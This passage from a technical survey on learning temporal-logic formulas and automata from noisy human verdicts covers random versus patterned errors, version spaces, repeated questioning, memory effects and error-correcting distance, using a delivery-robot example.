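| | 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.75 |
| | 0.15% | 0.027% | 5.5 |
| | 0.1% | 0.006% | 15.8 |
| Altered letters | 4.0% | 21.5% | 0.18 |
| | 0.92% | 5.4% | 0.17 |
| | 0.38% | 1.3% | 0.30 |
| | 0.12% | 0.030% | 4.1 |
| | 0.079% | 0.002% | 39.5 |
| Counting rule | 1.2% | 2.6% | 0.48 |
| | 0.25% | 0.40% | 0.62 |
| | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| | 0.079% | 0.11% | 0.72 |
| | 0.025% | 0.035% | 0.71 |

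When altered letters and the counting rule each made 0.079% of the device's answers wrong, the learner removed nearly all the errors caused by altered letters, but with the counting rule, the learned automaton had more errors than the device. In every group of runs with the counting rule, the learned automaton was closer on average to the noisy device than to the original.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues conclude that the algorithm behaves well under random noise and poorly under structured noise. The table supports this only when fewer than about one answer in 400 is wrong. Above that rate, random noise does more harm. At an error rate of about 1%, random flips left the learned automaton wrong on 12.6% of words, compared with 2.6% for structured noise from the counting rule at a slightly higher error rate.

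In these experiments the device stores its answer for each word and repeats it, so the random errors are persistent too. The counting rule differs in that its errors on different words follow a pattern. Khmelnitsky and colleagues leave to future work answers that change when a question is repeated.

Ye and colleagues added a fourth device that errs only on words beginning with a forbidden sequence. The original automaton rejects all these words, but the device accepts each with probability ½. Over about 300 tests, the learned automaton was slightly closer to the original than to one that accepts all such words, with average ratios between 1.18 and 1.31. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that the learner can partly eliminate bad behaviour. The evidence is weak, because random answers contain no information about the right verdict, so the tendency towards the original must come from the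 learner.

### Why the pattern matters, and what carries over to formulas

Khmelnitsky and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem. With random flips, the probability is 1 that no computer program can list exactly the words the device accepts. If the flip rate is p, any fixed prediction of the device's verdicts is right on n given words with probability at most max(p, 1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. At a flip rate of 0.1%, this is below 1 in 20,000 for 10,000 words. Since there are only countably many programs, the probability that any of them is right on every word is also zero. The same holds for altered letters under a mild condition, which automata for "a until b" satisfy. The counting rule, however, is a short program, so a learner can come closer and closer to it by adding states.

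This explains why random errors are hard to imitate, but not why filtering fails at higher flip rates, since the theorem holds equally at 0.1% and 1%. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, the original automata had 20 to 60 states, while the learned ones averaged 67 states at a flip rate of 0.1% and 183 at 1%. The learner treats each disagreement as a flaw in its hypothesis, so at higher rates it probably uses most of its rounds adding states to fit wrong answers, which may be why filtering fails.

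The numbers don't transfer to people who answer questions about LTLf formulas. Random errors did more good than harm only at rates below about 0.25%, while the people in the surveys misjudged between 2% and 27% of traces. In a session of 16 answers, an error rate of 0.25% would leave 96% of runs with no error to filter. The gain at a flip rate of 0.1% also fell to 2.3 when words averaged 9 letters, a length closer to what a person could read.

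The contrast between scattered and patterned errors should carry over, and may well be sharper. Scattered errors are unlikely to fit any short formula, so a learner that prefers short formulas and can tolerate a few disagreements has some protection against them, but a misconception can often be written as a short formula. The automaton learner could generally only approximate the counting rule, because exact counting takes unlimited memory. A learner that considers A to D can perfectly fit the answers of a person who judges by B, and B is no larger than C. However, the experiments included only one kind of structured rule, and it produced only wrong acceptances.

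### Silence and error

A person who isn't sure about a trace can say so or guess. Saying so does less damage. C differs from A on t3, t4 and t6, from B on t1, t3 and t4, and from D on five traces. If the person skips any two traces and judges the other four correctly, at least one answer still counts against each of A, B and D. If they judge all six and get one wrong, C still contradicts the fewest answers. But if they get both t3 and t4 wrong, C contradicts two answers while A and B contradict one each, so C looks worse than either.

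Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, prove a general version of this for learning conditional preference networks. These networks record what someone prefers when one choice can depend on others, such as red wine with meat and white with fish. The learner shows two options that differ in one attribute and asks whether the person prefers the first.

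An adversary chooses in advance a set of questions that won't get a correct answer. On these questions, a limited oracle says "I don't know" and a malicious oracle gives the wrong answer. Both give the same answer when asked again, and the learner doesn't know which questions are affected.

Even unanswered questions can make learning impossible. With n two-valued attributes, each depending on at most k others, a particular preference may show up in only 2^(n−1−k) questions. If the oracle answers none of them, the learner can't discover that preference. For 11 attributes and k = 1, the oracle would have to leave 512 questions unanswered, but if an attribute may depend on all the others, one is enough. Likewise, a single "not sure" about t3 leaves the temporal formulas C and C′ indistinguishable.

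When the bad questions are more spread out, the learner can replace a doubtful answer with a majority vote over n − 1 neighbouring questions, each of which changes one other attribute. At most k of these neighbours have a different true answer. Alanazi and colleagues show that the vote is correct with up to n − 2 − 2k silences among the neighbours, or up to ⌊(n−1)/2⌋ − k − 1 wrong answers. For 11 attributes and k = 1, the vote tolerates up to seven silences or three wrong answers among ten neighbours.

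With a malicious oracle, the learner has to put every question to a vote because it can't tell which answers are wrong. If the oracle only withholds answers, the learner needs a vote only on the questions that go unanswered. According to *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021), the model in which these oracles originated assumes that equivalence queries still get correct answers, so a counterexample can expose a wrong hypothesis. Alanazi and colleagues do without equivalence queries, so their learner lacks this check.

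Silence is still better than a wrong answer when the questions are about traces, but a vote among neighbouring questions can't be relied on. Most neighbouring questions in a preference network have the same true answer, and temporal formulas don't guarantee this. For example, C rejects the lone pickup t2 but accepts every other one-step trace, so a vote among those neighbours would unanimously give the wrong answer for t2.

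## Can one wrong answer remove the intended formula for good?

One wrong answer permanently removes the intended formula from a hard version space. A wrong answer contradicts the intended formula by definition, so the learner deletes that formula and every equivalent one. Later correct answers can't bring it back because they can only delete more formulas. A longer equivalent formula can't enter later either, because it would also have to fit the wrong answer.

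If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then n answers are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how often the intended formula would remain after 10, 16 and 32 answers, roughly the minimum, average and maximum for Roy and Huang's learner on free traces.

| Error rate | 10 answers | 16 answers | 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 85% | 72% |
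| 2% | 82% | 72% | 52% |
| 5% | 60% | 44% | 19% |
| 10% | 35% | 19% | 3% |

For the intended formula to have a 95% chance of remaining after 16 answers, the person can get no more than about one answer in 310 wrong. The most accurate group in the surveys of temporal logic misjudged about one trace in 50.

These figures are the same whether or not the person would repeat an error if asked again, because the learner never chooses the same trace twice. Once it has a verdict on a trace, all the remaining candidates agree with that verdict, so the trace can't distinguish between them. Misconceptions change the figures because they cause errors in clusters. Someone who misjudges only idle traces may get through many runs without an error and then make several in one run. For the same average error rate, more runs would then be free of errors than the table suggests.

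### Two answers and no contradiction

Suppose again that the person wants C, "every pickup has a delivery with it or after it", and that the learner considers only A to D. It asks about t1, the lone delivery, and the person correctly says yes, which removes B and D. It then asks about t3, the idle trace, and the person wrongly says no because the robot delivered nothing. C accepts t3, so the learner deletes C. Only A, "a delivery happens", remains. A fits both answers, so the learner detects no contradiction and reports it. A robot can satisfy A by delivering one parcel and then picking up ten more that it never delivers.

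One more question, about either t4 (p,d,p) or t6, could have exposed the error. A accepts t4 and C rejects it, so a correct "no" to t4 would have eliminated A, the last candidate, and shown that something was wrong. But the learner asks questions only to distinguish between candidates, so it asks neither once A is the only one left.

When questions are chosen efficiently, a wrong answer tends to lead to another candidate instead of a contradiction. For example, two well-chosen questions are enough to separate four candidates, because each of the four possible pairs of answers fits a different one. After a yes to t1, the answer for t3 decides between C and A. After a no, the answer for t2 decides between D and B.

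If the learner asked about all six traces, there would be 64 possible sets of answers, and only four would fit a candidate. Any two of the four candidates differ on at least two traces, so a single wrong answer would always produce a set that fits none of them. The four extra questions are unnecessary if the person makes no mistakes, so an efficient learner leaves them out.

In Roy and Huang's learner, the follow-up questions can't produce a contradiction. Each answer rules out only one of the two formulas being compared, so once the learner has its first hypothesis, it always has a candidate left. Someone could answer every follow-up question by tossing a coin and still get a formula at the end. The learner reports failure only if no formula in its class fits the initial sample.

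### Empty, wrong or larger

An empty version space is the best outcome because the learner at least discovers that there is a problem, though not which answer caused it. After "yes" to t1, "no" to t3 and "no" to t4, the learner could drop the answer on t3 and get C, or drop the answer on t4 and get A. In this example, a correct "no" to t6 would resolve the ambiguity, because the answer on t3 would then be the only one whose removal leaves a candidate.

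The second outcome is a wrong survivor, such as A after two answers. The third needs a larger hypothesis class. Suppose the class also contains

E = F d ∧ G(p → F d),

which requires at least one delivery and also that every pickup has a delivery with it or after it. E is A and C joined by "and", and its size is 8. Its verdicts on t1 to t6 are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, the same as C's except on t3. If t3 is the only trace that the person misjudges, E fits all six answers, including the wrong one.

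| Hypothesis class | Answers | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| A to D | t1 yes, t3 no | A |
| A to D | t1 yes, t3 no, t4 no | none |
| A to E | t1 yes, t3 no | A and E |
| A to E | t1 yes, t3 no, t4 no | E |

If the class contains only these five formulas, a search by increasing size reaches E as follows. Up to size 3, the run matches the one without errors and leaves only A. At size 5, the learner considers C, but the wrong answer on t3 rules it out. At size 8, the learner admits E because it fits both answers so far. The learner then needs a trace on which A and E differ, and t6 (d,p) is one of the shortest. The person correctly answers no, which rules out A and makes E the hypothesis.

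E passes the admission test because the test checks a new formula against all the stored answers and assumes they are all true. If the person had judged all six traces at the start, with the same single error, no formula up to size 5 would have passed. The algorithm would have kept trying larger formulas until it reached E, without treating the failures as a sign of a wrong answer. In both cases, the learner treats the mistake as evidence that the person wants a more complicated formula.

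(In the full grammar, the learner could absorb the error with a smaller formula. F G d has size 3 and means that a delivery happens at the last step. It also fits all six answers, but it rejects a day on which the robot delivers a parcel and then stands idle, which C accepts.)

Roy and Huang's identification theorem no longer applies, because the intended formula C is in the hypothesis class but has left the version space. The learner still stops when all its remaining candidates are equivalent, but now they are equivalent to E. If the person had wanted E, every answer would have been correct, the theorem would hold, and the learner would have found the right formula. The answers alone are not enough to determine whether the person wanted C or E.

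E is much closer to C than A is. C and E disagree only on traces in which nothing happens. Of the 1,024 possible five-step traces, C and E disagree on one, while C and A disagree on 311. E, the larger formula, therefore does less damage here, but a few random checks would almost never catch it, whereas they would probably catch A. The learner also grows more confident in E as more answers come in, which is a separate problem.

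Roy and Huang's optional final test on random traces could catch A in this way. They suggest that if the test fails, the learner can add the new verdict to its sample and resume. That wouldn't restore C, because the wrong verdict on t3 would still be in the sample. With E in the class, the learner would move from A to E.

### How easily a formula absorbs an error

Camacho and McIlraith showed that a wrong label alone can't rule out every LTLf formula. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021) explain how to build one that fits all the labels. For each pair of an accepted and a rejected trace, they write a small formula that describes the first point at which the two differ. They then combine these formulas so that a trace qualifies if it satisfies all the small formulas for at least one accepted trace. For the six answers above, this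 gives a formula that fits every label but that nobody would want, since it means only that the first step has a delivery and the trace doesn't have exactly two steps.

Formulas built this way are large, so a learner biased toward small formulas has to search for shorter ones. To measure how wrong labels affect such a search, Gaglione and colleagues generated 148 sets of labelled traces from common specification patterns and flipped up to 5% of the labels in each set. On both versions they ran an earlier program that looks for the smallest formula fitting every label. With a limit of 15 minutes per set, it timed out on 36 of the original sets and 124 of the noisy ones. The average formula size rose from 3.76 to 5.96. This may understate the effect, because the average presumably covers only the runs that finished, which were probably the easier ones.

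Their sets contained between 12 and 1,000 traces, and the program couldn't ask questions. In the larger sets, a 5% flip rate means dozens of wrong labels, and fitting them takes a complicated formula. An active learner with 16 answers has far less to fit. Sixteen verdicts can come out in 65,536 ways, and for intended formulas of size 7, Roy and Huang's learner generated up to 5.1 million formulas. Many of those are equivalent or nearly so, and they don't cover all the combinations, but with so many available, one will often fit all 16 verdicts even when one verdict is wrong.

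### Wrong hints in place of wrong verdicts

Roy and Huang didn't test their learner with wrong answers. The learner returns only formulas that agree with every answer, so after one wrong answer, any formula it returns must disagree with the intended formula on at least that trace. Its success rate at exact identification would therefore be zero, though an experiment could show how far off the result usually is.

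Roy and Huang's closest test of this question used wrong hints. A first-level hint is a type of problem, such as a missing event or events in the wrong order, and each type stands for a family of formula patterns. A second-level hint is a requirement that every acceptable execution should meet. The simulated teacher gave wrong hints by naming a type whose family did not include the intended formula, or by stating a requirement that does not follow from that formula. All its verdicts on traces were correct, and the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival. Roy and Huang don't report wrong second-level hints for the environments.

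| Wrong hint | Use of the hint | Free runs that succeeded | Environment runs that succeeded | Average questions (free / environment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 | 16.2 / 12.5 |
| first level | to order candidates | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 | 15.7 / 12.6 |
| first level | to exclude candidates | 74 of 100 | 43 of 80 | 13.7 / 8.8 |
| second level | to exclude candidates | 58 of 100 | not reported | 15.1 / – |

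Wrong first-level hints did no harm when the learner used them only to decide which rival formula to compare next. When it used them to exclude formulas, about a quarter of the free runs and nearly half of the environment runs failed. The learner also asked fewer questions on average in the runs with wrong exclusions, so the number of questions alone would have made the hints seem helpful.

Excluding a formula because of a hint is less final than excluding it because of a verdict. The learner first searches the formulas that fit the hint, and widens the search if none of them fits the verdicts. Correct verdicts can therefore bring back a formula that a wrong hint excluded, which is probably how most of the successful runs with wrong exclusions found the intended formula. The learner has no such fallback for a wrong verdict.

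But some of the failures may have been trivial. In Roy and Huang's example, the intended formula was G F a, the wrong hint was F a, and the learner returned F G a, which differs from the intended formula only on the empty trace. The teacher chose its wrong second-level requirements to rule out as few acceptable short traces as possible, which makes such near misses more likely. Roy and Huang don't report how many there were.

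### What it takes to recover

To get C back, the learner must have kept the individual answers so that it can withdraw one and rebuild its set of candidates from the rest. In *Generalizing Version Spaces*, Hirsh (1994) described version spaces as fundamentally limited because they admit only candidates strictly consistent with the data. He proposed giving each piece of information its own set of candidates and intersecting the sets. In the example, "yes" to t1 allows A, C and E, "no" to t3 allows A, B, D and E, and "no" to t4 allows C and E. Only E is in all three sets. If the learner leaves out the set for t3, both C and E remain.

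A learner that stores only its current candidates can't withdraw a wrong answer, because a list containing only E doesn't show which answer removed C. In *One-sided instance-based boundary sets*, Smirnov, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and van den Herik call withdrawing an example a difficult problem for version spaces and propose a representation designed for it. A simpler option is to keep the answers themselves. In *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets*, Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (1997) show that most version-space operations can run directly on the stored data if the learner can efficiently decide whether any candidate fits the data.

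Roy and Huang's learner already has most of what it would need to rebuild its candidate set. It stores every verdict and all the smaller formulas it has generated, whether or not they fit, because it builds larger formulas out of them. After the wrong verdict on t3, C is still in memory, and the learner can even use it as a part of E, but it never uses C as a candidate again. Rebuilding the set would take little time, since an entire run for a formula of size 7 took eight seconds on average, and the person wouldn't have to answer anything again.

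*Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) describes a working system of this kind for automata learning. Ferreira and colleagues point out that standard learners store observations only in the structure they use to build the model, so if an observation turns out to be wrong, the learner has to start again and repeat many tests. They add a component called the Reviser, which sits between the learner and the system under test and records every observation. When a new test contradicts an old one, the Reviser replaces the old result and restarts the learner, which rebuilds its model from the record without repeating the tests.

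Ferreira and colleagues tested the Reviser on models of 36 real systems, including some that other researchers had learned from network protocols and bank cards. They added random noise that changed at most 0.1% of the symbols sent or received. The usual remedy for noise is to repeat each test several times, take the majority result and never revise it. With that remedy, 79.5% of runs ended with the correct model, compared with 95.5% with the Reviser. The Reviser runs also repeated tests, but they often succeeded with fewer repetitions, and Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to this.

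Keeping answers separate from candidates should also work for temporal formulas, but the success rate may not be the same. The Reviser acts when two tests give different outputs for the same inputs. Tests of these systems often share their opening inputs, and each input produces an output, so even different tests can conflict. A verdict on a trace, however, does not constrain the verdicts on its prefixes. For example, C accepts d, rejects d,p and accepts d,p,d. Two verdicts can therefore contradict each other directly only if the person judges the same trace twice, and a learner that asks only about distinguishing traces never repeats one.

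A learner that only lowers a candidate's probability after a disagreement never deletes C, so it doesn't need to withdraw an answer to recover it. A learner with a hard version space has no evidence that the verdict on t3 is wrong as long as E fits all the answers. Even if it withdrew that verdict, it would be left with C and E, which differ only on idle traces, so it would have to ask the person about an idle robot again to choose between them.

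## When does asking the same question again help?

Asking about the idle robot again helps if the first "no" was a slip, because the person will probably give the right verdict next time. Suppose each verdict is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The learner shows the same trace an odd number of times and accepts the majority verdict. With five repeats, the majority is wrong if three, four or five verdicts are wrong, which has probability

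10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

For p = 0.1 this is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or 0.86%. The table shows how often the majority is wrong at other error rates.

| Error rate of one verdict | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.12% | 0.008% | 0.0005% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 0.27% |
| 20% | 10% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 29% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 97% |

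In the running example, the learner needs verdicts on t1 and t3 to find C. At a 10% error rate, it keeps C after both questions 81% of the time if it asks each once. Asking each five times and taking the majority answer raises this to 98%, but requires ten answers instead of two. A wrong majority, though rarer than a wrong answer, still removes C permanently.

### How many repeats are enough?

Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, gives a general guarantee. Generalized binary search always asks the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, as the learner did when it began with t1. In the noise-tolerant version, the learner asks each question R times and deletes the candidates that disagree with the majority. Let n₀ be the number of questions the search needs when every answer is correct, and α the highest error rate on any question. Nowak assumes that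 α is below ½ and that errors are independent, even when a question is repeated. His theorem says that, with probability at least

max{0, 1 − n₀e^(−R|½ − α|²)},

the search ends after exactly Rn₀ queries and returns the correct candidate.

For 16 questions, a 10% error rate and a 5% total chance of failure, the theorem requires 16e^(−0.16R) to be at most 0.05, so R must be at least 36.05. That means asking each question 37 times, for a total of 592 answers.

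Exact arithmetic gives a much smaller number. By the union bound, the chance that at least one majority is wrong is at most the sum of the chances for the 16 questions. With seven repeats, the sum is 16 × 0.27%, or 4.4%, so 112 answers are enough. Five repeats would give 13.7%.

Part of the gap comes from the way Nowak states the theorem. His proof bounds the chance of a wrong majority by 2e^(−2R|½ − α|²), and this stronger bound requires only 21 repeats. The leading factor of 2 allows for deviations in both directions, but only too many errors can make the majority wrong. Without that factor, the number of repeats falls to 19. The repetition formula in *S2* (2015), a paper on learning the labels of points in a graph, keeps the 2 in the exponent and would also give 19 for 16 points.

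The rest of the gap arises because this kind of bound doesn't account for verdicts with a 10% error rate varying much less than coin tosses. A sharper bound that does, (2√(α(1 − α)))^R, equals 0.6^R here and requires 12 repeats. This bound still overstates the risk when R is small, and an exact calculation shows that seven repeats are enough.

The number of repeats needed also depends on the error rate. By the same exact calculation, three are enough at 2% and 17 are needed at 20%. Since α is the error rate on the hardest question, one confusing trace can determine how many repeats are needed for every question in the session. If the person misjudges t4 (p,d,p) 40% of the time, five repeats only reduce the error to 32%.

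If the learner doesn't know in advance how many questions it will ask, Nowak says it must assume the worst case, in which n₀ is the number of candidates. For the 5.1 million formulas in Roy and Huang's largest searches, his bound would require 116 repeats per question, while an exact calculation gives 31. The learner can use fewer repeats by allowing each new question a smaller chance of failure. If the nth question gets 5%/(n(n + 1)), the total chance of failure never exceeds 5%. The first question then needs five repeats and the sixteenth needs 13. Nowak conjectures that repetition always increases the number of answers needed by a logarithmic factor. His other method avoids this increase by reweighting candidates instead of deleting them.

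### When the usual answer is wrong

Repeating a question finds the verdict that the person gives most often, which is right only if they misjudge that trace less than half the time. Suppose they want C but usually feel that an idle robot has failed, so they reject t3 with probability 0.8 each time. The majority verdict is then wrong 94% of the time with five answers and 97% of the time with seven, so more repeats make the result worse. The vote may also look convincing, because at least four of five answers are "no" 74% of the time.

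An average error rate can hide this problem. Someone who misjudges one trace in eight with probability 0.8 and is always right about the others has an average error rate of 10%, the same as someone with an independent 10% chance of error on each answer. Taking the majority of five answers per trace raises the first person's error rate to 11.8% but lowers the second's to 0.86%.

*Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) notes that Nowak's assumptions may suit measurement error but not persistent errors. Alanazi and colleagues conclude that a system should never ask someone the same question twice if that person always repeats their answers.

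### People remember what they said

Even if the first error was a slip, the second verdict may not be independent of the first, because the person may remember it. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, tested this with a web survey in a laboratory. About 20 minutes and 127 questions after an early question, they asked people to reproduce their answer. Of these people, 60% did, and the researchers estimated that 17% did so because of memory. People can also reproduce an answer by chance or because their opinion hasn't changed. Within the survey, memory didn't fade as the interval grew, and an extra task designed to interfere with memory had no effect.

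Waiting longer before asking again does help. In *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) asked 3,809 members of a German panel to reproduce answers they had given four months earlier on an 11-point scale. Members gave the same answer in 29% of cases. The rate was 34% when they said they remembered the answer and 27% when they said they didn't, so memory probably explained few of the matches.

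These studies asked about opinions and behaviour, so their percentages don't apply to traces. People may remember a yes or no about an idle robot more easily than a point on a scale, but they may also confuse one long trace with another. A session of 16 traces probably takes minutes, so the 20-minute study is the closer comparison. Waiting several months would also give the person time to change their mind about what they want.

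Memory matters more if people want to appear consistent. Schwarz and colleagues cite psychological studies in which about half the participants strongly preferred to be consistent. People who scored higher on this preference also gave more stable answers when they repeated a questionnaire.

A learner could greatly underestimate the error rate if people repeat verdicts from memory. Suppose someone's first verdict on a trace is wrong 10% of the time. On each repeat, they have an even chance of remembering their first verdict and giving it again. Otherwise they judge the trace afresh, again with a 10% error rate. Their second verdict then matches the first 91% of the time, compared with 82% if they always judged afresh. A learner that treats the verdicts as independent would estimate from this agreement that the error rate is only 4.7% and that a majority of five verdicts is wrong 0.1% of the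 time, when the majority is actually wrong 7.6% of the time.

A person can answer consistently and still be wrong. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, but ratings of meaning correlated at only 0.445 between annotators. Since people who disagree with each other can each be consistent, a person's consistency is weak evidence that they are right.

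### Re-asking only the doubtful answers

If slips are independent, the learner can save effort, for example by repeating each question only until one verdict leads by three. At a 10% error rate, 73% of questions end after three answers, and the average is 3.7. The final verdict is wrong about once in 730 questions. For 16 questions, this takes about 60 answers instead of 112, and the chance that at least one final verdict is wrong is at most 2.2%.

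The learner can also ask each question once and return only to suspicious answers. Answers that remove most of the candidates are natural ones to recheck, because they are more likely to be wrong and their errors do the most damage. Suppose all four candidates are equally likely, the error rate is 10%, and the learner asks about t3 first. If the person says yes, only C remains and the answer has a 25% chance of being wrong, so the learner should ask again. If they say no, only C is removed and the chance of error is 3.6%.

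This test doesn't help a learner that always splits its candidates evenly, because every answer removes half of them and has the same 10% chance of being wrong. In the original run, the answers on t1 and t3 would look equally suspicious.

A conflict is another reason to ask again. In the earlier run, no candidate fit the answers yes to t1, no to t3 and no to t4. If only one answer was wrong, it had to be the answer to t3 or t4, so the learner should repeat those two questions. But if the learner stops before it asks about t4, no conflict appears and nothing prompts it to check t3.

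*CorrActive Learning* (Nallapati, Surdeanu and Manning, 2009), an early example of selective re-asking, shows how well it can work when there are many labels. Non-experts had labelled 7,042 short court-docket entries according to whether they recorded a particular kind of patent ruling. The program trained a classifier on these labels, then showed a legal expert the four entries where the classifier's prediction disagreed most strongly with the label. It retrained the classifier if the expert corrected any, and repeated the process.

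After about 40 rounds, the expert had checked about 160 entries and corrected about 100, and the classifier had steadily improved. The corrections covered about 1.5% of the data. If the data had no other errors, a random check of 160 entries would have found two or three. Nallapati and colleagues call the results preliminary because they come from one person in one sitting.

Nallapati and colleagues also simulated the process with random label errors and a program that always gave the right correction. With 20% of about 5,000 training labels wrong, the learner asked about roughly 820 labels, and about 80% of those were errors. At higher error rates, the classifier began to fit the wrong labels and became worse at finding them. Even at low error rates, it improved more slowly at first than when labels were checked at random. They suggest that correcting the most obvious errors may give little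 information about the boundary between the two classes.

This method wouldn't work with a hard version space. It finds suspicious labels by looking for disagreements with the current model, but every formula in a hard version space agrees with every answer. To use it, the learner would first have to consider formulas that contradict some answers. The docket experiment also had an expert to correct the non-experts, whereas a learner of someone's wishes usually has to ask the person who made the mistake again.

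### Revising the record

Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning, the framework that Ferreira and colleagues built around the Reviser, repeats questions and can also withdraw results. It learns Mealy machines, automata that produce an output after every input. The Reviser stores its record as a tree in which each branch holds a sequence of inputs and the outputs that followed.

When the learner asks a membership query, the Reviser looks for the answer in the tree and tests the system only if it isn't there. When the learner proposes a machine, the Reviser checks it against the tree and then runs new tests to look for a counterexample. If a new result changes what the tree shows for an earlier observation, the Reviser signals the learner to "prune", that is, to discard what it built on the old result. The simplest way to prune is the restart and rebuild described earlier, which works with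 existing learners.

Ferreira and colleagues describe two rules for resolving a conflict. The "most recent" rule suits a system that may have changed, because the new result replaces the old one and everything recorded further along the conflicting branch. The "most frequent" rule suits random noise. The Reviser counts all the results and gives the learner the most common one, choosing the newer result if there is a tie.

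For the delivery robot, suppose the person judges t3 three times and says no, no and yes. "Most recent" records yes, while "most frequent" records no. If errors are independent and occur 10% of the time, "most recent" still has a 10% chance of error after five answers, because it uses only the last one. "Most frequent" reduces the chance to 0.86%.

The framework can use the same two rules to select a final model, taking either the last one the learner produced or the one it produced most often. The experiments used "most recent" for observations and "most frequent" for models, so they don't show how well "most frequent" would work for observations. Ferreira and colleagues leave tests of that rule under heavy noise to future work.

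The 36 machines had 4 to 66 states and 7 to 22 possible inputs. Each input or output symbol had a 0.01%, 0.05% or 0.1% chance of being replaced with a random one by noise. At 0.1%, noise would affect nearly one in ten tests of 100 symbols. Ferreira and colleagues tried four learning algorithms and three levels of repetition, both with the Reviser and in the conventional set-up without it. At the lowest level, they ran each test at least five times and continued up to ten if fewer than 80% of the results agreed. The highest level used 20 to 30 repeats. They did over 18,000 experiments with 100 runs each.

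The overall success rate was 95.5% with the Reviser and 79.5% without it, but the difference depended heavily on the amount of noise. When noise affected 0.01% of input symbols, both set-ups could learn every machine, and the conventional one, without the Reviser, often needed fewer tests. The Reviser improved the success rate more at higher noise rates. For OpenSSH, a program for secure remote login, the best configuration at 0.05% noise succeeded in 100% of runs with the Reviser and 17% without it. Both used 20 to 30 repeats, but successful runs took an average of 19 million tests with the Reviser and 3.5 million without it. Where both set-ups succeeded often enough to compare, the Reviser reduced the number of tests by 6% on average.

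A wrong result can stay in the tree unless a later test checks it. Ferreira and colleagues tried reserving between 20% and 99% of tests for rechecking old results, but success rates didn't change significantly. Their ordinary tests already recheck earlier results, because testing a sequence of inputs also tests its prefixes. They warn that this may not hold in other settings, and it doesn't hold for verdicts on traces. A verdict on a trace gives no information about its prefixes, so a temporal learner would have to repeat old questions deliberately.

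The framework learns how a machine behaves from noisy observations, and repeating those is easier than repeatedly asking people what they want. Of its successful configurations, the one that used the fewest tests averaged about 6,400, which is 400 times the 16 answers in a typical run of Roy and Huang's learner. Unlike a person, a program doesn't get tired or try to appear consistent. If a person rejects t3 every time, no contradiction in the record would lead the Reviser to change that answer.

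## What helps when the same mistake comes back every time?

If the person says no to the idle trace t3 every time, the learner has to get its evidence from other traces. This is often possible because rival formulas usually disagree on more than one trace. A ("a delivery happens") and C ("every pickup has a delivery with it or after it") disagree on t3, t4 (p,d,p) and t6 (d,p). Someone who wants C and is wrong only about t3 will judge t4 and t6 correctly, and those two answers for C outweigh the one for A.

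### How many traces must two formulas differ on?

Suppose the learner picks the candidate formula that contradicts the fewest answers, and at most k answers are wrong. Let d be the number of queried traces on which the intended formula and a rival differ. The intended formula contradicts only the wrong answers, so at most k. The rival contradicts every correct answer on those d traces, and there are at least d − k of these. The intended formula is therefore sure to contradict fewer answers than the rival if d − k > k, that is, if d is at least 2k + 1.

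If d is 2k or less, no rule can guarantee the right choice, because the wrong answers can leave each formula contradicting at most k answers, and then either could be the intended one. Error-correcting codes rely on the same condition, since a receiver can correct k flipped symbols if any two code words differ in at least 2k + 1 places. Here, each candidate's row of verdicts is a code word.

Each row of this table compares C with one rival on the six traces, including E, which also requires at least one delivery.

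| Rival | Differs from C on | Distance | Wrong answers C can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | t3, t4, t6 | 3 | 1 |
| B | t1, t3, t4 | 3 | 1 |
| D | t1, t2, t3, t4, t5 | 5 | 2 |
| E | t3 | 1 | 0 |

If the class contains only A to D and the person misjudges only t3, C contradicts one of the six answers, A and B contradict two each, and D contradicts four. The learner can skip t2 and t5, because C still differs from each of A, B and D on three of the remaining four traces. Correcting one persistent error then takes four questions, compared with two in the run without errors.

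This protection depends on what the person wants. A and B differ only on t1 and t6, so if the person wants A and wrongly rejects t1, each formula contradicts one answer. No candidate fits, so the learner can detect that something is wrong, but it needs more traces to choose between A and B.

If the class includes E, the learner can't correct the error on t3 from the six traces, because E fits every answer and C doesn't. The learner could raise the distance between C and E to three by adding idle traces of two and three steps, on which they also differ. But someone who rejects t3 because the robot delivered nothing will reject the longer idle traces for the same reason, so the number of errors will rise as fast as the distance. New traces help against a misconception only if the person still judges enough of them correctly.

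G F a and F G a are the extreme case because they differ only on the empty trace. Their distance is one even if the learner asks about every trace, so no set of questions can repair an error on the empty trace. This hardly matters, since a robot that does anything, even idling, produces a nonempty trace.

### Fewer possible executions, less redundancy

A learner that asks only about executions that can happen spares the person some odd questions, but it may lose the traces it needs to correct errors. If the robot always starts its shift empty, t1, t5 and t6 cannot occur. C then differs from A and B only on t3 and t4. If the person wrongly rejects t3 and correctly rejects t2 and t4, then A, B and C each contradict one answer, and the learner can't choose among them.

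Longer executions can restore the distance. A and C also differ when the robot picks up, delivers, idles and picks up again. But long traces are harder to read, and in some environments the learner may need very long ones. Some of the wrong hints that Roy and Huang constructed for their simulated environments ruled out acceptable executions only on traces with 14 to 26 steps. Their learner also found about 300 rivals per environment run that no feasible trace could separate from its hypothesis, compared with 12 to 20 per run on free traces. Those 300 are harmless if the environment never changes. Rivals that differ from the intended formula on just one or two feasible traces are more of a problem, because one persistent error can lead the learner to choose one of them.

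### Letting counterexamples expose the errors

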